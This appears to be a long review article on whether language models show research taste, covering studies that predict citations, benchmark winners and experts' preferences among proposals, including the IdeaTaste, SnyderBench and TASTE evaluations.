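The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. During training, it makes eight attempts at each pair, and reasoning like that in the attempts that score above the group's average becomes more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no attempt beats the average, so the judge learns nothing from that pair. Training includes no explanation of why a paper attracted citations, so the judge has to learn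 from the rewards alone which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers.

Tong and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%, not 50%. The best judge, based on the open model Qwen3-30B, improved from 70% to 83%. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all published later than those in the training pairs, it improved from 72% to 83%.

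A judge could score well by recognising famous authors or fashionable topics, so Tong and colleagues ran two controls. In one, both papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer science academic and came from the same quarter and subcategory. In the other, they used software that compares the meanings of texts to select 245 pairs with similar content. Training still raised the scores of the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points. Author, date and broad topic therefore can't account for the whole improvement, though two papers by the same academic may have co-authors who differ greatly in fame.

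The judgment carried over only partly to other fields. Qwen3-30B gained 3 to 7 points in mathematics, physics and the remaining fields when it trained on computer science alone, and 10 to 17 points when it trained on all the fields. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, which no version had trained on, the fully trained judge improved from 65% to 71%, a difference of nine pairs.

A bigger limitation is that the abstracts given to the judge show that the experiment worked and roughly how well. A researcher choosing a direction doesn't have this information. These scores therefore measure an ability to recognise influential papers once they are written. The management pitches leave out the results, so they are closer to the choice that researchers face.

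### Predicting which method will work

Two other studies scored predictions against experimental results. In both, the goal was fixed and the task was to predict which of two methods would perform better, so they tested tactical judgment.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026; listed by ICLR as *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*) tests whether models can predict which of two methods scored higher on the same benchmark. It uses 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, with names and results removed from the descriptions. GPT-5 chose correctly 61% of the time without special training. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights was right 77% of the time, or 71% when it had to give its reasons first. Before fine-tuning, that model scored either 20%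 or 30%; the paper gives both figures. Scores so far below 50% probably reflect unusable or inconsistent answers more than bad judgment.

No method appears in both the training set and the main test set, but the two sets cover the same years and often the same leaderboards. The model may therefore have learned which families of methods won on a given benchmark and applied that knowledge to other methods from the same period. A researcher choosing a method doesn't have this hindsight. Mule and colleagues do report that the skill carried over to leaderboard results from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis.

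In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than all of the model's training data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 77%.

Wen and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that untrained models do no better than guessing, because they counted an answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea whichever was presented first. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on 65% of the rest. Training may therefore have raised scores partly by making the models more consistent.

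The full system, which also searches for related papers, was right on 29 of 45 pairs about language processing, while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. The experts had worked or read widely in the area and spent about nine minutes on each pair. A gap of seven pairs isn't conclusive, but the experts' score suggests that people find this task very hard.

Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea also didn't make the system pick it.

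### Elicited or taught

Training on verdicts may help so much for either of two reasons. A model may already have learned from its reading what makes research succeed, and may use the verdicts only to learn how to apply that knowledge to the question, which AI researchers call elicitation. Or it may learn the judgment itself from the verdicts, while its reading mainly lets it understand the proposals. If the first explanation is right, wide reading does give a model good judgment early, though bringing it out takes some work. If the second is right, a model will judge badly in any field that lacks a good record of verdicts, however large the field's literature.

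The strongest evidence for elicitation is how well some models do without training on the task. Off-the-shelf models were right on about three-quarters of the pairs of management pitches. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 82% on Tong and colleagues' main test, within the margin of error of the best of the trained judges. But that test used papers from before 2025, and GPT-5.4 may have read both those papers and later ones citing them. Tong and colleagues give results on 2025 papers only for the smaller open models.

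The learning curves suggest that training taught the models something new, rather than just showing them what the question meant. A few hundred examples should have been enough to show that, but Tong and colleagues' judges kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Extra reading also did little for untrained models in Wen and colleagues' test. Summaries of whole papers raised GPT-4.1's score from 42% to 53% on a subset of 600 pairs, but summaries based on abstracts lowered it to 39%, and no leading model did well even with the search tool.

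An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same verdicts to models with different amounts of knowledge. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale. The 6,000 pairs that raised GPT-4.1 by 25 points raised GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, by only 9, to 54%. So verdicts aren't enough if the model learning from them is weak. But GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons less well and its training data ends in September 2021, and Wen and colleagues suspect that both matter.

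Tong and colleagues trained eight models as judges on the same citation pairs. The table shows each model's scores on general tests of factual recall and mathematics before this training, and its accuracy as a judge afterward. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Base model | Factual recall | Mathematics | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained | Trained, on 2025 papers |
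|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 45% | 5% | 62% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 62% | 28% | 73% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 74% | 50% | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 78% | 58% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6% | 81% | 64% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 48% | 46% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 79% | 58% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 20% | 79% | 70% | 83% | 83% |

Across the eight models, accuracy on the main test after training has a correlation of 0.97 with the mathematics score but only about 0.4 with factual recall. Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts slightly better than Qwen2.5-32B but judges far less accurately. This suggests that reasoning ability matters more than knowledge when models learn from verdicts. However, seven of the eight models scored between 4% and 7% on recall, so knowledge hardly varied, and a trivia test only crudely measures how much scientific literature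 a model has absorbed.

The last column hints that reading does matter. Qwen2.5-32B beats the much smaller Qwen3-4B by 82% to 77% on the main test, but loses by 74% to 81% on papers from 2025. Both learned from the same verdicts, but Qwen2.5-32B came out in September 2024 and Qwen3-4B almost a year later, so the smaller model's training data probably included more about what researchers were working on in 2025. Recognising papers can't fully explain Qwen3-4B's result, because it scored 80% on pairs that appeared after its release. The two models differ in other ways, but a general advantage in reasoning should have helped Qwen3-4B on the older papers as well.

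In the management study, training on verdicts seems to teach a model a field's standards, while wider knowledge or greater capacity seems to help with cases the verdicts don't cover. After training, Qwen3-4B did at least as well as GPT-4.1 on ordinary management pitches, although GPT-4.1 almost certainly knows far more. But GPT-4.1 did better on the other social sciences. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33%.

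A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch, identical except that one reads an equal amount of other scientific text in place of materials science. Both would then train on increasing numbers of verdicts from materials science, from zero to 10,000. If verdicts mostly elicit judgment, the model that has read the field should improve sharply after the first hundred, and the other shouldn't catch up. Verdicts from chemistry should help it almost as much. If verdicts mostly teach judgment, the two models should converge as the verdicts accumulate, and verdicts from other fields should help much less. Using small models would make this affordable, but they may lack abilities that appear only in larger ones.

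### What citations and journals reward

A model that perfectly predicted citations and journal decisions could still be a poor judge of research. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue that these measures reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of venues and the networks between researchers more than the quality of the work. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit journals' documented preference for incremental work and established approaches.

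The damage depends on how closely verdicts follow merit. Let a be the correlation between the judge's scores and citations, and b the correlation between citations and merit. The correlation between the judge's scores and merit must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose the judge's correlation with citations, a, is 0.75, enough to pick the more cited of two random papers 77% of the time, and the correlation between citations and merit, b, is 0.5. The judge's correlation with merit could then be anything from −0.20 to 0.95. If the judge reflects merit and fashion in the same proportions as citations do, its correlation with merit is ab, or about 0.38, and it picks the better paper only 62% of the time. Nobody knows the true value of b, and predicting citations more accurately wouldn't tell us.

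Experimental results are a better target in this respect, because an author's fame doesn't raise a method's benchmark score. But they are available only when the goal has a benchmark, and someone first has to decide whether that benchmark is worth improving on.

A model can also predict a paper's success without judgment if its training data described that success. Restricting the test to papers published after the model was trained only partly solves this, because economists and management researchers often circulate drafts for years before publication. A model from 2024 may therefore have been trained on a draft of an article that a journal published after June 2025. The best safeguard is to test on unpublished work. Wen and colleagues tried their trained system on 35 ideas whose experiments had never appeared online, and it was right 64% of the time. That is encouraging, but the sample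 is small and the score is well below the system's 77% on published ideas.

### Choices without an agreed answer

Trehan and Chopra came closest to testing strategic judgment directly. From 19 recent machine-learning papers, they took the research goal, the main results and a direction the authors recommended for future work. They paired that direction with a plausible one from a similar paper and asked eight models which the project should pursue. The models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders, and chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose that direction in 61% of their answers.

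Agreeing with the authors doesn't prove good judgment. A rule that picked whichever direction was worded more like the paper would have agreed with them 80% of the time, more than any model did. Authors also suggest what suits their own skills and equipment, and some future-work sections list work that nobody intends to do. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat the models' choices as evidence of what models prefer and don't mark them right or wrong.

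The models often preferred the same alternatives. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction. If the models had chosen independently, with the same chance of rejection on every pair, that would have happened in about 11 pairs. The authors' direction may have been weak in those cases, or the models may share a bias, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

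Experts also differ in which proposals they prefer. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum researchers to compare pairs of proposals and tried to predict each person's choices. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Their system scored proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, starting with a general weighting. After 15 comparisons, it adjusted the weighting and added special rules for each researcher.

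The system scored 0.69 on a measure that requires the right answer in both orders and gives more weight to confident choices. GPT-5.5 scored 0.48 when given the researcher's 15 earlier choices in its prompt. But the general weighting alone scored 0.68, so personal feedback added very little on the 70 test pairs. Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge scored 0.64 after the same personal adjustment.

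No single ranking can match every researcher when they disagree. If two researchers make opposite choices on a share d of pairs, a ranking that ignores who is asking can match them at most 1 − d/2 of the time on average. If they agree on 70% of pairs, the limit is 85%. A model could exceed that limit only by learning what a particular researcher wants, which she may never have published.

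## What models propose when they choose the direction

To write a research proposal, a model has to think of possible directions as well as choose among them. Its own proposals therefore test more of its research judgment than its rankings of existing proposals do, but a bad proposal doesn't show whether the model failed to think of a better direction or thought of one and didn't choose it.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, was the first large test, with more than 100 language-processing researchers taking part. Human reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, though often less feasible. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, reported that the models' advantage shrank once people had carried the ideas out. Those models are now old, but rating ideas on paper is still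 a flawed test, because an idea can look better than it turns out to be.

### Predicting a field's next papers

*IdeaTaste*, which appeared in November 2026, compares models' research proposals with the papers researchers later published. It covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. In each area, the designers picked 20 to 22 landmark papers, collected the papers that had cited them by the end of 2025, and added everything that at least two of those papers cited. This produced libraries of 30,000 to 95,000 papers. An AI agent then had 20 steps to search a library and write one proposal, citing only papers it found there. In the main experiment, each model did this 300 times for each area and set of instructions. Across all the experiments, six models wrote more than 90,000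 proposals, which the designers compared with 11,566 papers published in those fields between January and August 2026.

They first compared what the proposals and the papers cited. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of library papers that both cite, divided by the number that either cites. Let a be the average overlap between each proposal and the 2026 paper closest to it, and b the average overlap between each 2026 paper and the proposal closest to it. The score is

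2ab/(a + b)

which is high only when both are high. Three hundred near-copies of one well-sourced proposal would do well on a and badly on b.

A language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A judge model then compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decided, for each part, whether any of them matched the paper. Rarer matches count for more. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match a similar 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers match a similar paper on the problem and 4% on the approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

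Researchers in the same field don't write identical papers either, so *IdeaTaste* also scores the 2026 papers against one another and calls the result the human level. On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No model reached half the human level on either measure, in any area or with any instructions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each 2026 paper had at least 1,135 other papers to match but only 300 proposals. When two of the models later wrote as many proposals as the field had papers, their scores rose only a little, so the number of proposals probably doesn't explain much of the shortfall. Timing is a bigger concern. People who published in August 2026 had read papers and used tools from earlier that year, and two papers may agree because both respond to something that came out in March. The agents' libraries stopped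 in December 2025. Four of the six models may have seen 2026 papers in training, yet they matched fewer ideas than the two older models did (14% of the human level, compared with 26%), so access to work from 2026 may not have mattered much. A better baseline would be proposals people wrote in late 2025, which would presumably also fall short of the human level, though nobody knows by how much.

### Choosing what and choosing how

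*IdeaTaste* found that models matched problems far more often than approaches, and concludes that they are limited less by knowing what to work on than by deciding how to pursue it. One example involves language models made up of many specialised parts, called experts. These models lose time whenever they have to fetch an expert from slow memory. A 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One machine-written proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next.

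The designers published a breakdown by part for two of the models. The table averages this breakdown over the four areas and, for the models, also over four sets of instructions.

| Share of 2026 papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24% | 36% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

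People also match one another about five times as often on problems as on approaches, because approaches are more specific. Llama 4 Scout reached 26% of the human level on problems and 31% on approaches, so relative to people it was no worse at choosing an approach than at choosing a problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and almost never matched a research plan, but even 8% is too low to show that it can choose what to work on.

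The effect of the instructions is better evidence about how models choose a direction. Some agents received only a definition of the area. Others also received an assigned topic, or an overview of the area's most common tasks and methods. A fourth group received assigned topics and could read earlier proposals by the same model. For the area of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals under each set of instructions as there were human papers. The human papers covered 200 different tasks. The model covered 36 with only the definition, 125 with assigned topics, and 192 when it could also read earlier proposals. So the model could work on most of the field's tasks when a program assigned the topics, but it covered far fewer when it had to choose for itself.

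The overview told the agents what share of recent papers each direction had, so they had the information they needed to avoid crowded directions. They apparently made little use of it. The model covered 39 tasks with the overview, about as few as without it. This suggests that knowing a field isn't enough for good strategic judgment, but the test isn't perfect, because a list of the most common tasks may have encouraged the agents to choose those tasks.

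### Proposals that no paper shared

A model can fail to predict a field's next papers and still have good judgment, because a proposal has to depart from the consensus to supply what the consensus misses. Comparing the six models supports this. Expert reviewers gave the highest overall ratings to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, K2 Horizon and Qwen3.8-27B, the three models whose ideas matched the 2026 papers least. Llama 4 Scout had the most ideas that matched and got by far the lowest rating.

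*IdeaTaste* tried to answer the objection with a blind review. Eleven experienced reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper. Each document received two reviews, with scores converted to a 0–100 scale.

| | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 54 | 75 | 71 | 49 |
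| Proposals that matched a paper | 45 | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 45 | 61 | 47 | 38 |

The proposals that no paper shared did worst, mainly because reviewers thought they were less likely to work. This is some evidence, though not strong, that they were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. The two groups of proposals differ by eight points on expected success, by one point overall and hardly at all on contribution, with only 48 proposals in each group. The reviewers also belong to the research community whose consensus is in question, so they may mark down a good idea for the same reasons that nobody pursued it. In 86% of their reviews of proposals, they also correctly guessed that AI had written the document.

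Published papers also have an advantage on expected success. Failed projects often go unpublished (the file-drawer effect), so most of the papers described ideas that had already held up when tried, while the proposals were untested. Researchers' ideas might have looked less promising if the reviewers had seen them before anyone started work.

None of the six models *IdeaTaste* tested was at the frontier. It did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Of the models it did test, Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to one of Anthropic's cheaper lines, and Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run in compressed form on a single graphics card, according to *ИИ для ученых* (2026), a Russian guide for scientists from Троицкий вариант — Наука.

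Stronger models might do much better in the blind review. Reviewers scored DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals above the published papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, and only three points below them overall. That result covers just 16 proposals, but it suggests that the average gap in the table is partly due to the choice of models.

### Too many bridges

If wide reading gave models many ideas but no good way to choose among them, we would expect many of their proposals to connect one part of the literature to another, since such connections are easy to generate. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found an excess of these proposals. It used 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers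 that probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea of its own.

Chen and colleagues classified every idea on two axes with seven categories each. The first axis describes why a study is worth doing, for example because existing work contains a contradiction, lacks an explanation, or consists of separate strands that nobody has connected. The second describes how the study contributes, such as by deriving a formal result, building a tool or combining existing approaches. A language model assigned the categories, after two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and largely agreed with them.

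Connecting separate strands of work was the main motivation for 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of the nine models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas.

To measure how widely each source spread its ideas, Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 7

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i. H is 1 if the source uses all seven categories equally and 0 if it uses only one. It's easier to interpret 7 raised to the power H, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. On the first axis, this number is about 6.1 for the human papers. For the models, it ranges from 2.9 to 4.4.

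In a further test on 1,000 papers, two of the models read the full text of the earlier papers and worked from their own summaries instead of the abstracts. Their ideas then differed slightly more from the human pattern. Longer reasoning also increased the difference, raising the share of bridging ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Bridging ideas may still be good ones. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis connected two literatures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the models' ideas would work. The prompt asked for research gaps across several papers, which invites ideas that connect them, but the models preferred bridging ideas under other wordings too.

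The study also compares a model's first idea with an idea that a researcher kept. People may think of just as many combinations but drop them after a closer look, and reviewers may reject others as unoriginal. The excess of bridges is therefore what we would expect from broad knowledge without selection, but the study doesn't show which ideas the models would have kept if they'd had to choose among many of their own.

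One experiment suggests that AI agents also select directions badly. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and six days to answer them. Those papers' authors reviewed the results and found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned those directions because of low-quality or synthetic data. The experiment covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work.

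### The same ideas from different models

Models repeat themselves more than researchers repeat one another. *IdeaTaste* measures how much of each document is distinctive by comparing its ideas with those of its nearest neighbours, using the same five parts and weights as before. The human papers scored 84% to 88%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when given only a definition of the area. Scores were much higher when models were assigned topics, and K2 Horizon then came close to the human papers, at 77% to 85%.

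When assigned topics, four of the six models cited sources up to three times as diverse as those human researchers cited, but no model's ideas were as diverse as those in the human papers.

Different models also tend to propose similar ideas. Chen and colleagues scored how similar ideas were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the same earlier papers, the similarity between their ideas averaged 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 with Qwen3-8B's and 0.78 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Some of the similarity between the models' ideas may come from similar phrasing.

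Some models also agree closely about which ideas are good. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three models and two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 machine-written ideas. They then trained five copies of Qwen3.8-27B, each on one rater's scores, and tested how well each copy predicted every rater's preferences between pairs of ideas.

| Whose preferences | Copy trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Copy trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Copy trained on researcher 1 | Copy trained on researcher 2 |
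|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 91% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 92% | 71% | 60% |
| Researcher 1 | 54% | 60% | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 46% | 53% | 75% | 80% |

A copy trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences almost as well as a copy trained on Gemini's own ratings, but it predicted the two researchers' preferences only about as well as chance. A copy trained on either researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences 75% of the time. A copy trained on ratings from the third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted the researchers' preferences better than the Haiku copy did, at 67% and 62%.

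Two people are too few to represent researchers in general, and Gu and colleagues collected the models' ratings somewhat differently from the people's. But if the pattern holds more widely, someone who asks Haiku for advice and then checks with Gemini will learn little from the second answer.

Gu and colleagues also used the ratings to train small models to propose ideas suited to each researcher. One researcher preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Those margins could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so it's too early to say whether training on a researcher's ratings improves the ideas models propose.

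### Designs and questions

SnyderBench, a political science test by Hall and Myers, did include frontier models, and it scored the choice of question separately from the design of the study. It is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. Hall and Myers showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics, which yielded more than 260 usable proposals in total.

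The graders were AI models and PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. They saw each proposal beside a condensed version of one of his highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They first chose the design that would answer its question more convincingly, then the study that would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody already knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost every new model won most of its comparisons on design. The newer models looked for natural experiments, where an outside event or rule affects only some people, almost at random. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 93% win rate on design. This fits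 the strong results on experimental judgment in TasteVal.

The models did much worse on the value of their questions. No OpenAI model won more than half of those comparisons, according to 杨's report, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did not. One good result could be luck, since there were 19 models and about 15 proposals from each.

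The choice of papers probably exaggerates the difference between the two skills. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists now demand stronger evidence of cause and effect, so a modern design has an advantage. But highly cited papers are likely to address questions that the field found important, and the models' proposals hadn't been selected that way. Hall and Myers would like to test the models against ideas that Snyder hasn't published yet, which would remove both problems.

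A harder problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality in political science may not be a meaningful target, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second suggestion can explain these results only if graders could tell which papers were written by people, as many of the *IdeaTaste* reviewers apparently could.

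Disagreement alone wouldn't make the models lose, since graders who chose at random would give them half of the comparisons. Suppose instead that two graders each have a slight preference for Snyder's questions, choose them 60% of the time, and otherwise decide independently. They would agree on

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of pairs, which is barely more than chance, yet the models would still win only 40% of comparisons. The models' questions could therefore be worse on average even though graders hardly ever agree about a particular pair.

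But graders this inconsistent are a poor guide to how good a model is. A model with better questions might win only slightly more than half of its comparisons. It would also be hard to train a model to choose better questions, because it could learn so little from the graders' choices.

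## Judging proposals in AI alignment, where the literature is thin

Wide reading should help a model less in AI alignment than in most other fields. The field is young, so there is less to read, and much of the reasoning is in forum posts and company blogs, which models recall poorly because few other documents discuss them. Some of what researchers know isn't public. When Baig and colleagues built *TASTE*, their benchmark of judgment about safety proposals, they had to tell the human judges to ignore unpublished projects that a model couldn't have known about. Experts also disagree about which problems matter, so a model has no settled opinion to learn.

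A more basic difficulty is that much alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. Other sciences can correct such judgments over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. In alignment, researchers could discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous system.

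Bowkis and colleagues conclude that most alignment research at a given moment could be right or wrong without anyone being able to tell. A model that reads a mistaken literature will learn its mistakes, and training it on reviewers' verdicts won't remove the mistakes that reviewers share.

On the other hand, a young field may have the most to gain from ideas that older fields already use. Alignment researchers call models they deliberately train to misbehave "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. Baig and colleagues had their judges discuss disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores, which resembles a method, published in an ecology journal, for collecting expert estimates. The discussion seems to have helped. For confident judgments, the revised scores agreed with outside colleagues 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the average of the two partners'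 earlier scores. Each figure is based on about 50 comparisons. A broad reader is well placed to suggest such borrowings, though someone still has to see which problem in alignment needs them.

### How *TASTE* works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have motivated it. One question was why defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes) score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after release. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals per question, and a mostly automated selection kept three for each of 45 questions. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which Baig and colleagues thought improved quality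 but reduced novelty.

Four of the ten researchers judged each set of three proposals. They scored each proposal from 1, for a typical machine-written idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues took each researcher's scores separately and kept only the pairs with strong confidence and a two-point gap. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

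The 77% estimate for human experts is approximate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that could come from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which surplus pairs Baig and colleagues removed, and random choices gave figures from 70% to 82%.

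### Scores close to guessing

Of the nineteen models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models on general agent tasks.

If a model guesses on 92 independent pairs, its score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

Fable 5 was therefore about 1.9 standard errors above chance, which would be fairly good evidence of skill if it had been the only model tested. But if 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 59.6%. The scores as a whole also look much like guessing. They average 52%, and their standard deviation of 5.1 points is almost exactly what guessing would produce. These comparisons are rough, because different models tend to make the same choices and the same proposals recur in several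 pairs.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% with brief reasoning to 60% with long reasoning, and longer reasoning brought the same gain when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions, more than three standard errors above chance.

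Baig and colleagues think the overall score is lower partly because models focus too much on the question. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Although the judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, that was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs.

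This bias can explain why models did worse than chance on those pairs, but removing it didn't lead to good judgment. With the question hidden, Fable 5 still scored only 47% on them. On the other 74 pairs, its score fell from 69% to 61%, although hiding the question made no difference on average across the five models. The 69% may therefore be partly luck, and about 65% is probably a fairer estimate for such pairs.

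Scores also depend on how the task is worded. The main scores come from asking a model to predict which proposal a particular anonymous researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion, Fable 5 again scored 60%, but Opus 5 scored 62%, up from 51%. *TASTE* therefore gives little reason to think that Opus 5 has worse judgment than Fable 5.

Showing models the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals had mixed effects. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which training techniques a researcher seemed to like.

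### Novelty and importance

One result in *TASTE* favours breadth. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (easier for two people to finish in the time available), and which was more novel. They compared these ratings with the models' overall preferences and the researchers' preferences.

| The model's rating of | Correlation with the model's preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
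|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models rated as more novel, but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. The models mostly chose the proposals they rated as more important, and those ratings had little relation to the researchers' choices.

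If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, always picking the proposal that a model rated as more novel would match the researchers about 65% to 72% of the time, which is better than any model's main score. This rule would need a test on new pairs, since it's easy to find a rule that works once the answers are known. The researchers also weren't rating novelty itself, so the proposals that models rated as novel may have had other merits. Still, apparently the models' knowledge of this thin literature was enough to identify something that experts valued, and their errors were in judging what mattered.

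### Preferences without results

*TASTE* can't show whether a model would recognize an outstanding human idea, because Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal. Few of them were outstanding, as only 14% of the researchers' scores were a 4 or a 5.

The reference answers are also the researchers' opinions. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth the effort, so a model that correctly disagreed with the researchers would lose points. One researcher's preferences determined the reference answer in 38 of the 92 pairs, and a model could score badly largely by disagreeing with that person. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and some of the proposals were outside their specialities.

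Baig and colleagues also describe a small trial in a real setting. In December 2025 they entered two machine-written proposals in the selection for the fellowship. The selectors didn't notice that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals can't establish much, and the researchers had already picked these two as the best of 40.

### Completing other people's papers

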